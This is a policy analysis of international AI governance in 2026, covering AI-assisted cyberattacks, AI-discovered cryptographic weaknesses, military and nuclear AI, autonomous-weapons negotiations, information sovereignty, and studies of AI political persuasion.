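Evidence of harm came later than evidence of ability. On 3 November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not seen a matching rise in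 attackers exploiting flaws.

Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that none of the weaknesses involved was new. AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attackers were using software designed for testing defences, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Withholding Claude Mythos from the public would therefore have done little to prevent this rise, though it may have prevented something worse.

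On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers using AI had been targeting organisations across several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Skinner notes that the FBI did not identify the attackers. It is therefore unclear how much of the autumn's activity came from criminals, whom every government wants to stop, and how much came from other governments.

### The cryptography discovery of December 2026

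Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. Unlike an ordinary software flaw, a weakness in it has no quick fix, because organisations have to replace the method, which can take years. Many had already begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand future quantum computers.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards.

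*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials had been discussing the work privately with the companies since the summer, and that Google had also made progress, though less. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

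The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, in two US statements that seemed to conflict. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a joint statement, the NSA and two other US bodies said they posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). Both could be true if only a government with enormous computing power could exploit the weaknesses, and only against a few valuable targets.

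Britain's account fits that reading. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and that his agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He left it to the NSA to explain why the details were secret. Britain kept its end-of-2030 deadline for moving its highest-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography.

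Disclosure had been much easier in July, when the weaknesses did not yet affect any system in use. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos helped the company weaken HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and attack a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was still choosing its new cryptographic methods and could learn which ones to trust.

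China has also used open testing. In September 2026 it published 119 proposals for new security standards and invited researchers everywhere to attack them. Researchers at universities in Finland and China credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). These designs were also experimental. Both countries have been open about systems that nobody uses, but this does not show what either would do if it found a way to read a rival's messages.

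### What other governments could infer

A foreign government can be fairly confident that the December weaknesses are real. Britain vouched for the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI also moved up the replacement of their own cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027, an expense companies rarely take on for show.

It should also expect others to find the weaknesses. At least two companies found some independently, although they did not reveal whether they had found the same ones. The Chinese results suggest that laboratories outside the United States could make progress too, and Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". Knowing that there is something to find also helps a laboratory decide where to use its computing power.

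It is much harder to judge whether the NSA has used the discovery or plans to. The secrecy about methods is weak evidence either way, because an agency would withhold them from criminals whether it wanted only to protect the public or wanted to read foreign messages. The warning is better evidence of good faith, because any government that acts on it becomes harder to spy on. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies expected. But new encryption protects only future messages, and intelligence agencies can store what they intercept today in the hope of reading it later. The NSA could therefore have given a sincere warning and still hope to read old messages.

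A cautious rival would probably assume the worst. It would know that the US government had a head start of months, privately informed at least one close ally, and worried about China getting the same knowledge. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, as saying that companies should act in the interest of "the American people and the world". He also described cooperation with them as essential to American "commercial leadership and our national security", which Chinese officials would have noticed. When American companies take their discoveries to the NSA first, it may look suspicious from abroad, just as China's 48-hour reporting rule does to some Americans.

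The sensible response for any government is to replace its vulnerable encryption, since doing so threatens nobody. Some may hesitate to adopt methods that the US recommends. In 2014 the US standards agency dropped a random-number generator from its guidance after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. A government with this concern can choose its own methods, as China is doing, or rely on ones that researchers in many countries have tried and failed to break. It may also start looking for the weaknesses itself, and will then face the same choice about what to disclose.

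### Voluntary rules for states

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states behave in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly endorsed them, and all UN members reaffirmed them in 2021. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law or knowingly let others launch unlawful attacks from their territory. They should also encourage people to report software flaws responsibly.

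The norms do not clearly forbid spying, and a state can encourage others to report flaws while keeping its own collection of them. They still go further than a joint statement of concern, because they describe specific conduct that governments can criticise. But no UN body decides who was behind an attack, so a government that breaks the norms can deny it. In 2017, less than two years after the General Assembly endorsed the norms, malware that spread from Ukraine disabled banks and government offices, and Russia denied responsibility.

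A UN working group discussed these questions until July 2025, when its members agreed to replace it with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. The new body gives every state a regular place to discuss threats, apply the norms and help countries with weak defences. Like the working group, it decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russia has long wanted a binding treaty, whereas the United States and its allies prefer to apply existing international law. They are wary of a treaty partly because Russia and China use the phrase "information security", which can cover hostile ideas as well as malicious code.

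Establishing a permanent forum was a modest success, given how badly relations between its main members had deteriorated by 2025. But the forum is poorly suited to deciding whether states should disclose security flaws or keep them secret, because the states with the most flaws to disclose have the strongest reason to block a decision.

### A treaty against criminals

States have gone further on cybercrime. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote in December 2024, after negotiations that Russia initiated. The convention requires members to outlaw acts such as breaking into computer systems and to help each other collect electronic evidence. Around 70 states, including China, Russia and Britain, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, as did the European Union. The United States did not sign there and said it was still reviewing the text. Forty states must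 ratify the convention before it takes effect.

The main objection is that members can ask one another for evidence of any serious crime, whether or not it involved hacking. The convention defines a serious crime as one carrying a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Human Rights Watch and other groups warned that some governments impose such sentences for criticising officials or for same-sex relationships. Iran, by contrast, tried to remove several human rights safeguards during the final negotiations but lost the votes.

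The safeguards answer only part of the objection. A member may refuse a request if it has good reason to think the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. Britain could use this to protect an exile, but two governments that both jail their critics would not want to refuse each other. How the treaty is used therefore depends on how each state defines crime.

Technology companies also worried that prosecutors might use the convention against researchers who look for security flaws in order to report them. The convention lets countries require proof of dishonest intent for some offences but does not oblige them to. If honest researchers stopped looking, the remaining flaws would be more useful to criminals and intelligence agencies.

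The convention also barely covers a government's own hackers. Even where all sides agree that ransomware gangs are criminals, a state can shelter a gang that attacks only foreigners, and may find it useful.

### Accusations and export controls

While their diplomats discussed cooperation on AI, the United States and China kept accusing each other of hacking and spying. In August 2026, American law enforcement disrupted internet domains that it said Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using. Beijing warned Washington against "smearing" it, according to CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026). In September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis implied that American agencies were spying on Beijing. China called the CIA a "bandit", as CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reports.

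These accusations did not prevent the summit or the agreement there to set up an incident channel. Each government presumably expects the other to spy, even though it objects when this happens. The accusations do make it harder to share useful information about cyber defence, because an expert who knows how a country protects its power grid also knows where that protection is weak.

Washington has been much more willing to control powerful models on its own. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) called the result a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that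 month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

Trump's objection to rules that would "control and stifle" AI therefore does not extend to controls his own officials can impose and lift. A national order has practical advantages, since it takes effect in days and officials need not explain to a rival what a model can do. But other governments had no say in the order. A foreign hospital system that used one of the withdrawn models to check its own software would have lost access to it for almost three weeks.

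Foreign governments could ask for guaranteed access to such models for defence. But a model that finds flaws in a Brazilian hospital's software can also find them in American software, so Washington would be sharing the ability it is trying to contain. With an open-weight model from a Chinese company, these governments would not have to depend on American officials, but the attackers whom the NCSC described in November would have the same access to it.

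## Military AI and nuclear command

The United States and China have agreed that people, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This is one of their few specific joint statements about AI, but it covers only the last step of a decision that software can influence much earlier. Governments agree far less about other military uses of AI, because most large powers want the technology and expect their rivals to have it.

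### The nuclear statement of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House account that Lonergan quotes. The Chinese summary of the meeting included the same point, so the evidence for this agreement doesn't come from only one government.

The promise was easy to make because there is no sign that either government planned to let a machine launch a missile, and the United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The statement still allows both countries to use AI to detect incoming missiles, estimate the damage and recommend a response. A president could launch missiles because a program had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack without breaking the promise. Neither country can check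 whether the other is keeping it, because the workings of a nuclear command system are among a state's most sensitive secrets.

### What Bessent described after Shenzhen

Bessent's account of the November 2026 Shenzhen meeting goes well beyond nuclear weapons. According to Reuters, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He had a reason to make the agreement sound firm, since he counted it among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

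The Chinese accounts do not confirm a military understanding. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) presents human control of AI as Xi's own view of what the two countries should do, and does not mention armed forces. Xinhua's longer Chinese version does not mention a military understanding either. The only new joint decision in both versions is to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability".

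Beijing has not denied Bessent's account, and the presidents may well have said something like what he described. If they did, the action plan would be a natural place to record it. Until it is in writing, the understanding is weaker evidence of agreement than the nuclear statement, although it would cover much more.

Even if both sides accept Bessent's wording, it leaves a lot open:

- "Major" has no definition. If a Chinese drone near Taiwan fired at a Japanese patrol boat on its own, the attack would be small, but the United States has a treaty obligation to defend Japan.
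- Bessent also spoke of humans being involved when an operation is "launched". A commander could launch a thousand drones and leave each one to choose its targets.
- "Involved" could describe a general who spent weeks planning an attack or a tired officer who approves a list of targets every few seconds.

Some vagueness was probably unavoidable. Warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because sailors would react too slowly, and no navy would give these guns up. But a rule that clearly exempted them would also have to specify what else was exempt, and the two governments may not agree on that.

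### How military AI could lead to catastrophe

Much military software, such as programs that predict when an engine will fail, is very unlikely to start a war. The danger is greatest where AI speeds up fighting, interprets warnings or advises people who control nuclear weapons.

When automated systems react to each other, they can do damage before people have time to intervene. In May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices down by about 9 percent and most of the way back up within an hour, before most investors understood what was happening. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre warned that a "flash war" could develop in the same way. One country's drones might fire at what their software classified as an attack, and the other country's drones might fire back, many times over, before either commander had read the first report. Stock exchanges can halt trading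 and cancel clearly erroneous trades, but no authority can halt or reverse an exchange of fire between two armies.

In 1983, Soviet satellites falsely indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had probably triggered the warning.

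Better software might have avoided that mistake, but AI learns from examples, and there are no examples of a nuclear attack by one nuclear power on another. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that a system might therefore do well in simulations and fail in real operations. An enemy could also tamper with the system's training data so that it ignores certain threats. Officers under pressure may rely too much on a program because its advice looks more objective than a colleague's.

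Real attacks are hard to detect reliably because they are so rare. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on any given day, and that a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. An alarm then has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would rise to about 9 percent, so the officer on duty should still expect an alarm to be false.

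If leaders in a crisis think there is a 1 percent chance of an attack that day, an alarm from the original system is about 91 percent likely to be real, assuming false alarms are as rare as in peacetime. But forces move in unusual ways during a crisis, and these movements may be unlike any data the software has processed. If the chance of a false alarm rose to one in ten, the chance that an alarm was real would fall to about 9 percent. The leaders would not know which figure was right, and they might have ten minutes to decide how to respond.

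AI could also make nuclear war more likely even if it has no role in nuclear command. Submarines and mobile launchers protect a country's nuclear weapons because they are hard to find. If a rival's AI could track them by combining satellite images, sonar and radio signals, the country might fear losing its arsenal in a surprise attack and plan to launch at the first warning. Human control over launches would not remove this danger, because the people deciding would have the same fear.

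### How the nuclear powers voted

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on AI in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Mexico led the drafting. The resolution demands that humans keep control of these systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming this. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

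| Vote | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|
| For | None |
| Against | France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Abstained | China, India, Pakistan |

Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against, according to the United Nations.

The reasons the nuclear powers gave for their positions in the table do not suggest that they want to give machines control of their weapons. Britain, France and the United States objected that the resolution left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, as RSIS explains. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover more dangers and to recognise that nuclear powers differ in how they run their command systems and how much they disclose.

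Britain, France and the United States voted against a demand they had already promised to meet. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to stop even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. This is probably right, so the vote is better evidence of who they think should make the rules than of how they would use AI. The objection about benefits had some merit, because a system with fewer false alarms would be safer, but they could have supported human control and published their reservations.

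The United States has also turned against UN discussion of military AI in general. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee approved, by 166 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, a resolution that set up a three-day meeting and urged countries to address AI's military opportunities and risks. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but now voted no, alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Since the resolution only set up a short meeting and urged countries to act, Washington was presumably worried about what might follow.

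### Why restraint looks like weakness

Military AI resembles game (b), the prisoner's dilemma. One state can reject a limit because it expects to lead and wants the payoff of 4 for racing alone, while another can reject it because it expects an attack and fears the payoff of 0 for holding back alone.

The United States expects to lead in military AI. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and lists the gains armies hope for, including faster intelligence analysis, better target selection and autonomous vehicles. China has the same ambitions but is further from achieving them. It acknowledged in a 2021 official paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation", but it has kept developing the technology.

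Countries that fear an attack can have an even stronger reason to automate. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders worried that an American strike would kill them before they could respond. Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter which, once switched on in a crisis, could detect nuclear explosions and pass the authority to launch to officers in a bunker. By most accounts, the officers still had to decide whether to launch. Perimeter gave Soviet leaders a way to retaliate even if they were killed, which may have reduced the pressure to launch on a doubtful warning. But it also brought the Soviet Union closer to an automatic nuclear response.

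The same pressure applies to conventional weapons in Ukraine. Russian jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can finish its attack without the pilot remains useful. Ukraine would lose soldiers and territory if it waited for Russia to accept a limit.

States under threat may also abandon limits they have already accepted. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Russia had never joined, and all five feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could lose the members most at risk of attack in the same way.

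### Three summits on military AI

A series of summits on the responsible military use of AI began in The Hague in 2023. Their documents are not binding, yet the two largest military powers, the United States and China, have stopped endorsing them.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
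| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Declaration | 35 of 85 present | No | No |

The Seoul document called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse the document but agreed to very similar wording with Biden two months later, so it may have objected to other parts of the document or to the forum.

The United States also announced its own Political Declaration on military AI at The Hague. Nearly 60 states, mostly friendly to one another, eventually joined, but China and Russia did not. They promised to test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version included human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that other states joined in November 2023 did not.

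Only 41 percent of the countries at A Coruña signed the declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* describes the Chinese position and quotes an article by Jin Liang of the Beijing Daily, a Communist Party newspaper. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, told the summit that weapons must always remain under human control and that countries should give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage". He also said that China would bring more AI into its armed forces but would not join an arms race.

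Jin gave different reasons for the two refusals. The United States, he said, wanted to protect its lead and write rules only with its allies. He said China found the principles vague and feared they would preserve the advantage of countries that had started earlier, while it was still catching up and needed room to develop its own systems. A Chinese party newspaper is not a reliable guide to American motives, but Jin was unusually frank about China's. He also said each country worried that the other would sign and cheat, which he called a prisoner's dilemma.

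The fall from about 60 signatures to 35 doesn't prove that governments now worry less about military AI, because the Trump administration has withdrawn from many international commitments and the terms of the earlier documents were different. But signing would have had few consequences, so a refusal is more informative than a signature. Neither the United States nor China wanted even a non-binding text that others could quote against it.

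### What counts as an autonomous weapon

China tells other governments that it supports banning some autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it called a weapon "unacceptable" if it had five features:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
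- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what humans expect.

Few real weapons, if any, have all five features. Armies have little use for a weapon that they cannot stop and that may attack their own soldiers. The law of war already forbids attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the fourth feature alone would make the weapon illegal. China could therefore sign a ban in these terms and probably keep all its current weapons.

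The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, circles over an area, searches for signals from enemy radars and dives into a radar without its operator's approval. As worded, the Chinese criteria would not make it "unacceptable", because it attacks only radars and does not learn.

The US Defense Department's policy, revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The policy allows such weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can differ from one weapon to another, and extra review for some systems. American officials have long argued in Geneva that existing law is enough, since a commander is responsible for an attack whatever weapon is used.

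China supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but one that would cover almost none of them. The United States recognises a wide class of autonomous weapons but opposes banning them. Either position would let both countries keep the weapons they want, although the two sound very different. China's support for a ban is therefore not support for the kind of treaty that most other governments mean when they call for a ban.

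### What states decided in Geneva

Most governments want stronger rules on autonomous weapons. In 2024 a UN General Assembly committee passed a resolution on them by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The 2025 vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the group's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted in favour.

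The negotiations take place elsewhere, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and works by consensus. Russia or the United States can therefore block an agreement there, even against a majority of 163 states. The convention also covers only conventional weapons, so even a strong treaty could leave nuclear command unaffected. Its members can't turn to the UN's scientific panel on AI for evidence either, because the panel's mandate is non-military.

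UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting to negotiate an agreement. In a video message to the November conference, he asked for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control or accountability.

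They did not get this. On 21 November, after a week of talks, members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Any resulting rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a 14th year. The Associated Press reported both reactions. The decision goes further than earlier ones because it gives members a task and a date. But they have put off settling their main dispute, and any one of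 them can still block the result in 2028.

### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty have a good reply to the claim that existing law is enough. Existing law does not specify how long or how far a weapon may search before a human has to check the situation again. The law of war requires a commander to judge, before an attack, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search for tanks in an empty valley, and six hours later it finds one beside a column of refugees. The commander's judgement did not account for the refugees, and the drone cannot make a new judgement in any sense that a court would recognise.

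The International Committee of the Red Cross, which called for binding rules before the Geneva talks, has proposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons but limit their targets, the area they cover and how long they operate. These limits would make accidental escalation less likely, since a weapon confined to a small area would be less likely to encounter a neutral ship.

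In 1995, members of the same convention set a precedent for acting early by banning lasers designed to blind people before any army had made them a standard weapon. According to activists cited by the Associated Press, drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widespread. If the activists are right, governments still have time to make rules before most armies depend on these weapons. The comparison is limited, though, because armies could manage without blinding lasers, while many now think they need autonomous drones.

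### The military case against one

The strongest military argument against requiring human approval for drone attacks is that nobody could verify compliance. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval and one that does not can be the same machine, differing only in a few lines of software, which its owner could change after an inspection. Inspectors counting missile silos did not face this problem. In a war with heavy jamming, a country that kept its promise would have drones that failed when they lost the signal, while a country that cheated would have drones that kept working.

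Opponents also argue that a machine may be more accurate than a frightened soldier, so a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. This may be true of some weapons, such as those that target radars. The argument is much less convincing for weapons that have to distinguish civilians from fighters, and a treaty could set different rules for the two kinds.

Cheating is a strong objection to a total ban but a weaker one to narrower rules. If its own forces can survive a first strike, a state loses little by keeping humans in charge of launching nuclear weapons, even if its rival does not. It also avoids destroying itself by mistake. This is why Biden and Xi could agree on human control without inspections. For limits on where and how long a weapon may operate, the strength of the objection falls somewhere in between. Investigators who recover a drone can sometimes reconstruct its route, even when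 they cannot tell whether a person chose its target.

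## Disinformation, censorship and the survival of governments

Many governments say that AI-generated falsehoods could destabilise a country, but some want to protect the public's access to reliable information, while others want to protect the state's authority over what people read and hear. Since 2025 the United States has treated many policies against disinformation as dangerous themselves, because it considers them censorship.

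Accurate information can bring down a government as easily as disinformation can. A forged recording of a president taking a bribe might set off mass protests, and a genuine one might set off larger protests. Someone who wanted to protect the public would expose the forgery and publish the genuine recording, but a president who wanted to stay in power might suppress both.

### Information sovereignty

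Information sovereignty is the claim that each state may decide what information circulates on its territory. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) reports that Russia proposed principles of this kind at the United Nations in 1999. They made little progress there but did better in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group that China and Russia lead.

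In June 2009 the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation signed the *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security*, which lists six main threats. Some, such as cybercrime and terrorism, would worry any government. The fifth is the spread of information that harms another state's political system or its "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". One example, in an annex, is "distorting the picture of the political and social system of a state". "Distorting" suggests inaccuracy, but the general definition requires only harm, so an accurate report on official corruption could count. The agreement also recognises a right to seek, receive and spread information, but for each member state rather than for individuals.

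Two years later China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary global code of conduct in the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 September 2011* (2011). States that joined would help curb information that "undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability". People could look for and share information only if they complied with national law, so a government that jailed its critics under its own laws could have joined and continued to jail them.

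Six states submitted a revised code in the United Nations' *Letter dated 9 January 2015* (2015). The revision replaced the reference to national law with one to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty most states have joined. McKune found that the new text still focused on the limits the treaty allows rather than the freedom it protects, and that it left out privacy. The General Assembly adopted neither version.

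The idea has had more lasting support than the code. At their 2025 summit in Tianjin, the organisation's members recognised states' right to regulate the internet within their borders, according to Armenpress' *SCO countries adopt final declaration*. In September 2026 their leaders approved a three-year plan on information security and signed a memorandum on AI, according to CADE's *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* (2026). A July 2026 statement from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (2026) calls attempts to discredit members' government agencies "unacceptable", whether or not the criticism is true.

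A country whose people get their news from American platforms, and increasingly from American chatbots, has reasons besides censorship to want more say over them. McKune notes that Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance made it easier to believe that the United States was exploiting its dominance of the internet. The Shanghai group also includes India, a democracy, but one that often orders platforms to block posts.

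China's 2023 rules for generative AI forbid services for the Chinese public from producing content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, or that damages the country's image. The rules also forbid false and harmful information, but only as one item on a longer list. Under a 2024 technical standard for testing compliance, a chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should. The second limit suggests that regulators don't want chatbots to avoid politics by refusing to discuss anything sensitive.

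These controls can affect people abroad. In the 37-country study that the United Nations panel cites, AI models rated countries more favourably if their governments controlled the media more tightly. Models are trained on online text, so a government that fills the internet with praise for itself may influence chatbots it does not regulate. Meanwhile, the United States has long funded software that helps people in China and Iran get round their governments' filters. Washington sees this as helping people read the news, but Beijing sees it as interference, which creates a security dilemma even if neither government lies.

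### Information integrity

The UN prefers the term "information integrity" for the aim of keeping public information accurate, reliable and open. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted without a vote in September 2024, describes access to "relevant, reliable and accurate information" as essential. It asks companies to label AI-generated material and to find other ways of showing where content comes from. Just before adoption, Russia tried to add a passage to the wider agreement saying the UN must not intervene in states' domestic affairs. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it.

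Members could agree on the Compact partly because it doesn't say who decides what is reliable. A government that regards its own statements as the reliable ones can endorse almost every line. Such a government would find it harder to endorse the UN Global Principles for Information Integrity, which Secretary-General António Guterres published in June 2024, because they call for free and independent media. But governments did not negotiate these principles, so they are not evidence of what states accept.

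European Union law makes part of this binding. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to "civic discourse and electoral processes". The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. The act mostly regulates how platforms recommend posts, sell advertisements and respond to complaints. It doesn't make false statements illegal, and other EU and national laws define which content is illegal. The UN panel likewise argues that governments should concentrate on the systems that spread and target content rather than on individual posts.

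### The American objection

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump signed an order that accused Joe Biden's administration of using the fight against misinformation to suppress Americans' speech. That July, in its AI Action Plan, Trump's administration told the US standards agency to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies can use to look for dangers in their systems. Companies can still work on the problem, but the government no longer lists misinformation among the risks it wants them to manage.

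Under the same plan, officials were to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. The administration therefore still worries about political manipulation through AI, at least by foreign governments.

Another order from July 2025, on "woke" AI, requires federal agencies to buy only language models whose answers are truthful and ideologically neutral. Officials then have to decide what counts as neutral, even though the administration objects to officials judging speech. The order is narrower than China's rules because it covers only what the government buys, and companies can sell other models to the public. But developers often use one model for many customers, so a condition in a government contract could change the answers that everyone gets.

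The dispute with the EU became serious in December 2025, when the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's platform, €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Senior American officials called the fine an attack on free speech. Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the act.

That fine is a weak example of censorship. The Commission objected to X's paid verification badges, its records of advertisements and its refusal to give researchers data, and it did not order X to remove any opinion. The American argument is much stronger against the duty to reduce risks to civic discourse. "Civic discourse" is vague, and a company facing a large fine may remove lawful posts to be safe. A future European government with authoritarian ambitions could also use this duty to justify censorship.

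### What the persuasion experiments measured

All three positions assume that AI can change many people's political views. The UN panel's most striking figures on this come from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study of 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale. Everyone except a control group then talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them, and all participants rated their agreement again. The study covered 707 political issues.

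The panel reports that post-training, the extra training developers give a model after it has learned from its main body of text, made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and that better prompting made them 27 percent more persuasive. These are relative increases in fairly small effects. The 27 percent comes from telling a model to use facts and evidence, which raised its average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Training a small open model to pick its most persuasive replies raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, but the same technique added less than one point on average for the leading commercial models.

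The panel also wrote that one optimised model shifted "opposition voters" by up to 25 points. David Rand, one of the researchers, used the same phrase in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The phrase is misleading because the study measured views on policies, not votes, and a voter can change their mind about a policy and still support the same party. An early version of the study estimates that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people who initially disagreed with a policy by 26.5 points, and participants as a whole by 15.9.

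In that combination, about 30 percent of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. But the inaccuracies didn't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. A law against false statements would therefore leave most AI persuasion legal, while a law against destabilising information could also cover persuasion that is accurate.

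Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion in a setting closer to real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. They asked people in three countries whom they would vote for if the election were held that day, before and after a conversation with a chatbot that promoted one of the two main candidates. The table compares people whose chatbot promoted one candidate with people whose chatbot promoted the other.

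| Election | Increase in stated support | Increase in stated support |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris, 3.1 points | Trump, 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney, 8.4 points | Poilievre, 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski, 9.5 points | Nawrocki, 6.3 points |

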